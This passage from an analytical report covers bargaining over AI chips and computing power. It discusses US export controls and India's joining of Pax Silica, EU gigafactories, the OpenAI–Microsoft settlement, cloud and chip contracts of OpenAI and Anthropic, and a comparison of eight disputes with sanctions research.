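That ration would soon have been too small. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.2 billion, pays part of the cost when researchers and start-ups rent chips from private data centres. It had more than 38,000 processors available by late 2025, and in February 2026 the technology minister promised 20,000 more. Some are weaker than an H100, but even without private buyers the programme would have used up much of the ration. So India gained a lot when Washington dropped the rule in May 2025, without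 making any particular concession in return.

Trade talks between the United States and India went much worse. In August 2025 Trump doubled the tariff on most Indian goods to 50%, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. Days later Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended a regional summit in Tianjin, his first trip to China in seven years. Many observers took the trip as a warning to Washington. In February 2026 Trump agreed to cut the tariff to 18%, and the two governments said they would increase trade in graphics processors and other goods for data centres.

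The Tianjin trip probably had little to do with this. Five months passed between the two events, and Trump said he was rewarding a promise to stop buying Russian oil. China was also a poor alternative source of technology, because India had kept Huawei out of its 5G networks and restricted Chinese investment after a deadly border clash in 2020, and Chinese firms had few AI chips to sell. India did take free technology from China. In January 2025 its technology minister said that India would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers, where DeepSeek would have no access to users' data.

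India wasn't among the founders of Pax Silica, which embarrassed the government at home. In January the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that Washington would invite it to join. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes some confusion in India about the group's purpose. Newspapers presented it as a semiconductor alliance, and some commentators called it a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain, although the State Department had always said it was mainly about AI. Joining required little of India and would protect it if the commentators were right. India signed on 20 February 2026. It could still buy Russian weapons and take part in Chinese-backed forums, since the text forbade neither.

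The US Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs on the same day. That ended the 18% rate India had just negotiated and gave India less reason to complete the trade deal quickly.

The day after India signed the San Francisco Declaration, the remote-access rule of November 2026 left India off its list of risky destinations. Singapore also signed but was put on the list, so signing alone can't explain India's treatment. The likelier reason is that Indian data centres have few Chinese customers. If so, India's long quarrel with China has done more for its access to chips than its membership of the group.

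### Europe's own computing plans

The EU's institutions stayed outside Pax Silica until June 2026, and the EU has meanwhile tried to depend less on computing power that others own. It has 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres where companies and researchers can use AI chips. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five much larger "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. It received 76 expressions of interest. Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000 chips, equal to the annual quota that the UAE reportedly won in May 2025.

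Almost all of those chips would be American, so the EU was in effect buying its way out of one dependence by deepening its dependence on American chips. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place.

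The plan still helps in some disputes. If Washington held up new shipments for a year, chips already in European data centres would go on working, and European companies would have less reason to press for a settlement. In the bargaining model this raises Europe's disagreement payoff for as long as the chips remain useful, which may be four or five years. The plan helps much less in a dispute over ASML's American components or a cloud company's compliance with an American court. The EU only changed its rules to allow the gigafactories in January 2026, so they can't affect any negotiation before about 2027.

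Europe's own chip designers could do little to replace American AI accelerators. France's SiPearl has designed a processor for supercomputers, but it is a general-purpose chip that works alongside accelerators, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. A French or German government facing an American cut-off could switch to models from the French company Mistral or to open-weight models, but it would have very few alternatives for chips.

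### What a coalition adds to a threat

A coalition strengthens an American threat against China only if its members would give up sales. Suppose Washington threatens to withhold a tool worth 20 to China, and a Japanese substitute would make up 60% of the loss. China then loses 8 if Japan keeps selling and 20 if Japan joins the ban. If Beijing thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Japan will join, its expected loss is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20 = 11, and it will concede up to 11 to avoid the ban. A declaration helps Washington if it persuades Beijing that Japan is more likely than that to join, but one that leaves Japan free to sell gives Beijing little reason to think so. The MATCH Act would do far more, because it would require Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling.

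Fearon's argument about sunk costs suggests that signing could still be a convincing signal if members suffered for it, for example because China punished them for joining. China has responded with criticism and little else, so signing is weak evidence of how far a member would go. China's restrictions on Japan are much harsher, but they began over Taiwan.

The San Francisco Declaration came four days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, which suggests that Washington wanted Xi to notice it. VOA presents the declaration as a way to protect supply chains while the two governments talked about AI safety. There is no public evidence that it changed the talks.

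Membership in a coalition also gives countries grounds to ask its leader for help. When Japan ran short of yttrium, it turned to Washington, and Business Today reports that American officials urged China before the Shenzhen meeting to export more rare earths to the United States and allies such as Japan. Beijing can now use a shortage in one member country to put pressure on the coalition's leader, since it could ask for an American concession in return for supplying Japan.

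Members have had less success in protecting themselves from American rules. Singapore and the UAE signed the declaration on 15 November, and the remote-access rule a day later added a licence requirement for Singapore and kept the UAE's existing one. Israel also signed, but Holland & Knight notes that the same rule requires chip factories and packaging firms to get a licence before they transfer certain advanced chips, unless Washington has cleared the designer, and that Israeli designers can't qualify for the easier of the two kinds of clearance. Qatar did well, securing its 300,000 chips eight days after signing, but its talks with Washington had begun long before. In late November Helberg was expecting the Netherlands to sign a declaration on protecting technology together, even as its foreign minister was in Beijing speaking against the MATCH Act.

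Pax Silica's texts contain no means of enforcement, as its critics say. Defenders reply that the group's value lies in joint projects to build supply outside China, and that denying things to China was never its main purpose. The members added in June fit that reply. Chile and Argentina produce lithium, Kazakhstan has a large mining industry, Panama has the Panama Canal, and none of them sells advanced chips that it could withhold. Chile also sends well over a third of its exports to China, and it would hardly have joined a group that asked it to stop. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reported plans for a joint shipping scheme and a consortium of investors. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that the State Department launched a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with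 allies.

Faster shipping doesn't help much if nobody has built the refinery. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) notes that Pax Silica isn't the first American attempt at such a coalition. The Biden administration started the Minerals Security Partnership in 2022 with a similar purpose, but China still refines most of the world's rare earths. Private investors still fear that Chinese supply will return to normal. In the earlier refinery example, they needed at least a 37.5% chance of tight supply before building. If members promised to buy enough of the refinery's output at a fixed price to raise its normal-market earnings from 40 to 80, investors would need only a 17% chance, and Beijing would find it much harder to deter them by occasionally relaxing its controls.

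Promises to buy minerals or guarantee minimum prices would cost Pax Silica members money, so they would be better evidence of commitment than a signature. The Pentagon has guaranteed a minimum price to one American producer, MP Materials, since 2025, and in February 2026 Vice President JD Vance proposed that allied countries set minimum prices for minerals together. The San Francisco Declaration mentions neither prices nor purchases.

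## Companies bargaining over compute: OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and their rivals

Governments decide who may buy AI chips, but companies negotiate who gets them first and who pays if they aren't needed. The two biggest buyers of computing power are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI computing power, some at their upper limits, and attributes about 89% of that to these two firms. Both have added suppliers quickly since 2025, partly to get more capacity and partly to keep any one supplier from dictating terms.

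### OpenAI's way out of its exclusive deal with Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to rent from anyone else. By 2024 OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The same day, Microsoft said it had exchanged its exclusivity on new capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere only after giving Microsoft the chance to provide it. Such a right restricts the buyer and costs the holder nothing until it is used. It also discourages rival suppliers, who may spend months preparing an offer and then lose the business to the holder. Oracle still signed a $300 billion contract with OpenAI during this period, so Microsoft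 must have declined to provide that capacity.

Microsoft had more leverage from its right to approve or block OpenAI's plan to turn its profit-making arm into a company with ordinary shares. If OpenAI failed to do this by the end of 2025, SoftBank could shrink a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion, so OpenAI was in more of a hurry to reach a deal. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking federal regulators to review the contract. The two companies replied in a joint statement that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic. Acting on the threat would have served OpenAI poorly, because even a quick inquiry would have run past its deadline and a public fight could have put off investors. The threat may still have worried Microsoft, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American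 competition regulator, was already investigating over other parts of its business.

OpenAI and Microsoft settled on 28 October 2025, when Microsoft agreed to the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal. In return it got about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion, the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032, and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. At first it also kept the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud. Microsoft had exchanged a right it often chose not to use for a very large order. Three weeks later it also agreed to invest in Anthropic.

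### The contracts with everyone else

Between 22 September and 13 October 2025, OpenAI announced plans for 26 gigawatts of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. It was also signing contracts with cloud companies, which buy many of their chips from the same designers. The cloud sums below come from *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on aktiencheck.de.

| Supplier | Size of the deal | Terms and status in early December 2026 |
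|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion | up to 4.5 gigawatts over about five years, from 2027 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | from the October 2025 settlement |
| Amazon | $138 billion | $38 billion signed in November 2025, $100 billion added in 2026 |
| CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | three contracts |
| Cerebras | more than $20 billion | until 2028; OpenAI has lent Cerebras $1 billion and holds warrants |
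| Nvidia | 12 gigawatts by 2030 | began as a letter of intent for 10 gigawatts |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 | chips that OpenAI helps to design |

The first five rows add up to about $730 billion. Adding the chip deals would count some money twice, because Oracle, for example, will spend much of what OpenAI pays it on Nvidia's processors.

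Many of these promises are not firm. In a September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of computing capacity. Nvidia told its shareholders that autumn that it might never sign a final agreement, and Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that the plan became a $30 billion share purchase in early 2026. OpenAI's contracts with cloud providers are harder to assess because it has published no share-offering document, and AIStockWire found that most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

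AMD's deal with OpenAI reverses the usual direction of payment. AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for about a tenth of the company at one cent a share. OpenAI earns them in stages as it installs more AMD chips and as AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a price of $600, at which the whole package would be worth $96 billion. AMD must hand over the shares if OpenAI meets the conditions, but OpenAI can stop buying and lose only the stages it hasn't earned. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported a six-year contract under which the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity. OpenAI should get access to the first of it in the first half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*.

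In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it subject to conditions, in a deal that also enlarged OpenAI's order for computing capacity from Amazon. Once a supplier has paid, such an investment ties it to the customer and gives it a reason to keep the customer financially healthy.

### What a take-or-pay contract does

Most large cloud contracts contain a take-or-pay clause, under which the buyer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppose a laboratory promises to pay a cloud company $10 billion a year, and a year later a rival offers the same capacity for $7 billion. Without the clause, the laboratory could switch or use the offer to negotiate a lower price. With the clause, it would still owe the first company $10 billion, so switching would bring its total bill to $17 billion a year. It therefore cannot credibly threaten to leave, and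 the price stays at $10 billion.

The take-or-pay clause also protects the laboratory if the supplier cannot back out. If a shortage pushes the market price to $16 billion, the laboratory still pays $10 billion. The clause therefore shifts the bargaining to the signing, when each side can still walk away.

Bargaining can start again if the buyer runs short of money. Suppose the capacity is worth only $6 billion to the laboratory, and no other tenant would pay the cloud company more than $5 billion. If the laboratory can credibly say it will go bankrupt, the cloud company does better to accept $5.5 billion than to insist on $10 billion. A very large debtor therefore has some leverage over a supplier that has built data centres for it, but only when the market has spare capacity.

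### Did Google's chips save OpenAI 30% before it used any?

Google now supplies its own AI processors, called tensor processing units (TPUs), to other companies. In November 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips without deploying any TPUs. It argued that Nvidia doesn't want to cut prices, because every customer would then ask for the same and investors would worry about profit margins, so it invests in the laboratories most able to leave, and the investment works like a rebate. That estimate fits the letter of intent, under which Nvidia would have invested $10 billion for each gigawatt, or 29% of the roughly $35 billion that Huang said it takes in per gigawatt.

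The bargaining formula shows how the gain from a sale would have to be split for the claim to hold. Suppose one gigawatt of equipment costs Nvidia $10 billion to make and is worth $60 billion to OpenAI (the $60 billion is invented). The gain from a sale is then $50 billion. If neither side gets anything without a deal, each gets $25 billion, which gives the actual price of $35 billion. A 30% saving means a price of about $25 billion and raises OpenAI's share of the gain to about $35 billion.

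OpenAI wasn't running TPUs, so they were only an outside option. For OpenAI to get a share of 35, Google's offer would have had to be worth 35 to it, or 10 more than Nvidia's chips at full price. If OpenAI had already been running TPUs that earned it 20 during a deadlock, its share would also have been 35, or (50 + 20)/2. SemiAnalysis estimated that TPUs were much cheaper than Nvidia's chips for the same work, so an offer worth 35 is conceivable.

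Nvidia had an outside option too. During a shortage it could have sold the same equipment to another buyer for 35, for a profit of 25. Selling to OpenAI at 25 would have left a profit of only 15, so the discount would make sense only if keeping OpenAI as a customer was worth at least another 10 to Nvidia. It might have been worth that much, because other programmers tend to follow the tools that the leading laboratories use.

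The 30% estimate has two bigger problems. First, Nvidia was going to receive shares for its money, so if the shares were worth what it paid, OpenAI got financing but no discount. Second, the $100 billion never arrived. The $30 billion that replaced it comes to $2.5 billion for each of OpenAI's 12 planned gigawatts, or about 7% of the price. OpenAI had itself weakened the threat of switching in mid-2025 by saying it was testing TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale. That November, Nvidia congratulated Google on its success and said its own products were a generation ahead, which is little evidence that it was paying customers to stay. SemiAnalysis was probably right that rival chips help a laboratory get better terms from Nvidia, but 30% looks like the most OpenAI could have gained from a deal that fell through.

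### Nvidia's power to ration

When chips are scarce, a place at the front of the queue can be worth more than a discount. Outsiders can't see the queue, so they can't check whether a supplier that promises such a place keeps its word. In 2023 Nvidia gave early access to its H100 to CoreWeave, a small cloud company in which it had invested, while the large cloud companies were designing chips to compete with Nvidia's. Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip start-up Groq, said in 2024 that customers were afraid Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were meeting its rivals. Nvidia hired him the following year. When critics raised a similar concern about Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, the company replied that it would treat every customer as a top priority, whether or not it held a stake in them.

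A supplier's threat to deliver late is weaker if the customer can buy elsewhere, and more customers could do so in 2026. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that AMD's newest racks were already running work for Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. According to the investment researchers 22V Research (2026), Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, indicated in September that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts from it in 2027 and 10 in 2028. EnterpriseAM says no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training. But Google trains its own models on TPUs and Anthropic trains Claude partly on Amazon's chips, so a buyer with skilled enough engineers can manage without Nvidia's chips.

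Nvidia has lost little from this so far. Its revenue rose from $96.2 billion in its second quarter to $107.6 billion in its third. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says demand for her chips also exceeds supply, so AMD couldn't quickly supply a large customer whose orders Nvidia had delayed. A laboratory that uses four kinds of chip is much better protected against Nvidia's pricing than against a disruption in Taiwan, because TSMC makes all four.

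The queue may also be shorter than it looks. In November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that several chipmakers were planning their production around the same orders from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that nobody could build data centres fast enough to use all the chips. OpenAI stands to gain from this warning, since suppliers who fear a glut offer better terms, but the overlapping contracts in the table support it. Fakti.bg reports an estimate that companies backed by Nvidia could provide about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue next year. Nvidia would find it costly to punish a customer in which it owns shares.

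### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic had to describe its position in public when it sold shares, which began trading on 19 November 2026. In its prospectus, published on 26 October, it wrote that its work depends on "access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Anthropic's cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its shareholders and competitors. Anthropic warned that they could put their own computing needs first and learn from its orders how its business works. They also sell Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that sales through the clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic could therefore also lose customers in a dispute with one of them over servers.

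Anthropic's main protection is software that moves work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The software, which Anthropic says took years to build, lets work continue elsewhere while talks with one supplier stall. The company's contracts vary widely in how easily it can leave them. The terms below are from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, with the Google and Microsoft minimums updated from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*.

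| Supplier | Chips | Sum | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs, on five-year leases | about $161.2 billion | no, except on default |
| Google | TPUs | at least $121.3 billion to 2033 | only if Google commits a serious breach |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Amazon's own and others | at least $110 billion to 2036 | only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
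| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $47.2 billion to 2033 | only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Nvidia | up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | only for late delivery or similar failures |
| Lambda | Nvidia | about $41.3 billion, into 2034 | yes, for $34.9 billion of it |
| AMD | AMD | expected to exceed $20 billion | only if AMD commits a serious breach |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts even if it leaves the machines idle, but Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains that it pays only as they deliver the capacity. The cloud companies must therefore spend first, and a firm order helps them borrow the money.

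Either party can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's share-offering document quoted by Willison (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) treats the exit as Anthropic's. The contract looks like the best one to have because Anthropic can leave if it finds something cheaper, but Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI developer, could also take the machines back within a quarter. At full delivery Anthropic will be paying about $3.1 billion a month for them. SpaceXAI probably won't end the contract, because it would lose that income, but it can ask for a higher price whenever capacity is short.

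In a smaller case, Lambda didn't secure a building lease in time, so either it or Anthropic may now cancel most of their contract. Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to cancel. It can still use that right to ask for a lower price if it could get better terms elsewhere, and Lambda can use it to ask for a higher price in a shortage.

Being short of capacity is expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and went from a $974 million operating profit the previous quarter to a $567 million operating loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without long contracts, the company has to fall back on this kind of short-term supply, which explains why it accepts clauses that leave it so little room later.

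### Suppliers that pay their customers

Suppliers now finance much of what they sell. When Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic in November 2025, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Alongside Anthropic's share sale a year later, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of its stock (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). These investments give them little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

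Some financing deals change the bargaining directly. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a credit line from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so Anthropic can borrow more as it becomes more dependent on Amazon's machines. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune, describes a $63 billion arrangement in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the sum still owed. For example, if $40 billion were still owed and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to reach the guaranteed $29 billion, and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

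Broadcom's total exposure could reach about $43 billion, which gives it a strong reason to be lenient if Anthropic gets into difficulty. But another agreement could give Broadcom more leverage. Anthropic may pay some of its rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, when it would be least able to refuse harsher terms, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price.

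Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier's investment comes back to it as revenue and can make demand look stronger than it is. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs such deals to compete with Nvidia, which also supports its buyers' financing. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School says supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that it doesn't rely on financing its customers to increase sales, and that the companies it backs earn most of their revenue from others. Anthropic says going public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding.

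### Commitments larger than revenue

By 10 November Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, some running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due by the end of September 2027, which roughly equals Anthropic's annual revenue of about $68 billion at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $17 billion. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, which should cover a bad year. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments because the contracts fix no amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses the mismatch between these commitments and Anthropic's customers,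 who can leave at any time.

OpenAI's finances are more stretched. The aktiencheck.de article, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in early December, almost 20% below its internal plan and no longer growing. Its contract with Oracle alone averages $60 billion a year from 2027. On 4 December, as investors took in the news, Oracle's shares fell 9.4%, CoreWeave's 12.2% and Cerebras's 17.7%.

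Oracle has the most to lose. OpenAI may account for 45% of its order book, and Oracle owes about $167 billion including leases, with a credit rating one step above junk. It said in November that it had raised all the money it needs for the current round of building, counting funds from its suppliers (ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026)). While the shortage lasts, Oracle could rent OpenAI's data centres to someone else if OpenAI failed to pay. In a glut, like the cloud company in the take-or-pay example, it would probably have to accept less. The two labs hold nearly nine-tenths of the contracts that AIStockWire counts, so if one ran into trouble, few other tenants could take over capacity on that scale.

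Altman answered the same worry in November 2025, when OpenAI was discussing $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. He said he expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 and wasn't asking for government guarantees. A few months later, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. It lowered the figure by that much without an open dispute with any supplier, which suggests that much of the original sum was never binding.

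### Competition inquiries

In January 2025 FTC staff reported that partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories often required the laboratory to spend much of the investment on its investor's cloud. They warned that this could make it harder for the laboratory to switch providers. Microsoft replied that its partnership with OpenAI had created a successful start-up and encouraged investment across the industry. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority concluded that it had no grounds to investigate the partnership as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it.

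The US Justice Department looked at Nvidia in 2024, reportedly to find out whether it penalised buyers who also used rivals' chips. Nvidia said it wins on merit and that customers are free to choose. As part of a case about internet search, the department also asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that this would hurt its ability to raise money, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. Anthropic's prospectus nonetheless listed further antitrust scrutiny of its ties to the cloud companies as a risk.

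An inquiry into a cloud company gives a laboratory that depends on it some leverage, because the cloud company has more to lose than the laboratory does if investigators read its contracts. OpenAI's executives evidently thought so in June 2025. Anthropic's response to the Justice Department shows the limit on that leverage, since a laboratory that relies on its suppliers' money has reason to defend them.

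## When threats and promises changed the terms: the cases compared

In each of the eight disputes, one side either threatened to withhold something the other needed or promised to supply it. The table shows where each dispute stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Who signalled | Threat or promise | Target's alternative | Cost to the sender | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese chip tools | United States | to control their exports itself, or exempt them if they matched its rules | sell to China and risk losing American parts | resentment among allies | both tightened their controls; the MATCH Act is pending |
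| The UAE and its neighbours | United States | chips, held back until the terms suited Washington | Huawei, which had few chips to sell | little, while other buyers waited | G42 gave up Huawei equipment; chip access grew from 35,000 chips to a temporary exemption |
| Malaysia and its neighbours | United States | tariffs, chip licences, blacklisting | no comparable supplier | small, since American cloud companies are exempt | export permits, a promise to follow American controls, a quick break with Megaspeed |
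| Nvidia's H20 and H200 | United States | permission to buy better chips | Chinese chips, and Nvidia chips rented abroad | part of its lead in computing power | China resumed magnet exports around the time the H20 returned, but let in few H200s |
| Minerals and Nexperia | China | to withhold metals and finished chips | weeks or months of stock | almost nothing at first, lost customers later | Washington shelved its 50 percent rule and the Dutch minister suspended his order; Japan's prime minister retracted nothing |
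| Taiwan and South Korea | United States | tariffs, with relief for companies that build in America | no other customer or protector of that size | dearer chips for American buyers | pledges of $250 billion and $350 billion; Taiwan refused to move 40% of its production |
| Pax Silica and rival offers | United States and China | help with supply chains; free models and a seat in a new body | deal with both | almost nothing | more than twenty governments signed, and none promised to refuse a sale |
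| OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI | a complaint to competition regulators | Microsoft could wait | delay past its own deadline | Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and got a $250 billion order |

Many of the changes in the last column are promises that nobody has yet had to keep.

### Five conditions

In theory, a threat or promise should work best when the target would lose more than the sender, has no good alternative during the relevant period, and hears a consistent message. It should also help if both sides can check compliance and the target believes that complying will end the pressure. None of the eight disputes met all five conditions from start to finish. The US exemption for the Netherlands and Japan in December 2024 came closest.

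Most senders had less to lose than their targets, and the exceptions did badly. Taiwan risked its own reputation as a supplier when it threatened South Africa, and it settled for talks. An EU blocking statute would mainly hurt ASML. During the memory shortage, American buyers would pay most of any tariff on Korean memory. But having less to lose isn't enough. Japan was losing far more than China over yttrium, yet its prime minister refused to withdraw her remark about Taiwan. The size of the demand matters as much, and senders who got what they wanted had usually asked for something small. The Dutch gave up one EUV sale and later a few older models, while Taiwan refused to part with half its chip industry.

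The quality of the target's alternative separates the successes from the failures better than anything else in the table. Carmakers had weeks of Nexperia's chips in stock and needed months to approve a substitute, and the Dutch minister gave way within seven weeks. G42 couldn't have filled its data centres with Huawei's chips. China could turn down the H200 because its companies had domestic processors and rented chips abroad. How long an alternative must stay poor for leverage to last depends on how far ahead the target plans. A carmaker worries about next month, G42 about the next two years, and a government building its own chip industry about the next ten, by which time almost every alternative in the table will have improved.

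The US government was rarely united. Cabinet members described the limit on chips for China differently, the Treasury and the Commerce Department quarrelled over Megaspeed, and the Commerce Department promised Qatar chips for American-run data centres three days after Trump threatened to tax such projects. The tax threat had no visible effect in the Gulf. But division didn't always hurt a government's position. The White House could tell European ministers that Congress was behind the MATCH Act, and the Dutch minister couldn't hand Nexperia back to Wingtech because a court had suspended its owner's control. Threats are more believable when the person delivering them can't stop them, but division makes promises less believable because everyone with the power to break them has to go along. Unity therefore matters mainly for promises, which Washington has found hardest to make.

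Checking compliance is easy for lithography scanners, which are large, few and dependent on the maker's own engineers. It is much harder for rented computing power, since Malaysia's trade ministry doesn't know who the customers are. China's mineral licences are also hard to check, because deliberate delays look the same as slow processing. Decade-long investment pledges have no date on which anyone could declare a breach, and Pax Silica's declarations contain nothing specific enough to break. Where neither side could check compliance, the parties tended to agree on general wording. The ability to check therefore seems to affect how firm a deal is more than whether there is one.

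The last condition fails most often. The Dutch tightened their controls three times and now face a bill that would remove their exemption. Malaysia promised to follow American controls and ended up on a list of risky destinations. G42 doesn't know what would satisfy the Commerce Department in April, and Chinese buyers saw Washington ban H20 sales and then allow them again within three months.

With China, the problem goes deeper than broken promises. Drezner (2026), in *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, separates coercion, which aims to change what a target does, from denial, which aims to keep the target from getting something. Coercion requires a clear demand, maximum pain, and a sender ready to stop when the target complies. Denial makes no demand, but the sender must be able to bear it for years, and other suppliers must cooperate unless one supplier has a near-monopoly.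 American controls on the best AI chips are a policy of denial, so China can do nothing to end them. When officials offered to relax the controls in return for magnets, they were using denial as if it were coercion. That gave China reason to doubt both that the controls were permanent and that any relaxation would last.

Eight disputes can't properly test five conditions. They are also eight that became famous, which excludes any threat that worked in private.

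### What larger counts of sanctions show

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott collected 115 episodes of economic sanctions between 1914 and 1990 and judged 40 of them, about a third, successful. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reexamined the 40 and accepted only five, which cut the success rate to about 4%. He thought that force, used directly or indirectly, had decided 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six weren't sanctions by his definition, and three were impossible to judge. Pape and Elliott continued the argument in the same journal, where his reply was *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

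About half of the cut therefore depends on crediting force with the result whenever a government used both force and sanctions, even if the sanctions helped. Pape's definition also excludes most of what happens in chip diplomacy. He counted only attempts to change a government's political behaviour by damaging its whole economy. In his terms, Trump's tariff threats against Taiwan are closer to a trade war, in which a state seeks better terms of trade, and the chip ban on China is a strategic embargo. He accepted that economic pressure can be useful in purely economic disputes. His count of only five successes is a reason for caution about using chips to change policy on war or territory, as China learned with Japan, but it is weak evidence about investment pledges.

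Both counts also left out most threats that worked without being carried out. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) addresses this gap by covering 1,412 cases in which a government threatened or imposed sanctions. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of these cases and only threatened them in 567. The success rate depends on how success is defined.

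| Definition of success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, partly or fully | 384 | 27% | 37.5% |
| The target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sender achieved more of its goals than the target did | 454 | 32% | 44% |

On the broadest definition of success, 262 of the 567 cases that stopped at a threat succeeded (46%), compared with 314 of the 845 in which sanctions followed (37%). In these figures, threats alone do somewhat better than sanctions but still fail more often than not. On the narrowest definition, joint efforts succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for governments acting alone. This supports Washington's wish to act jointly with the Dutch and Japanese, but it is only a correlation, since governments find it easier to assemble a coalition behind a reasonable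 demand.

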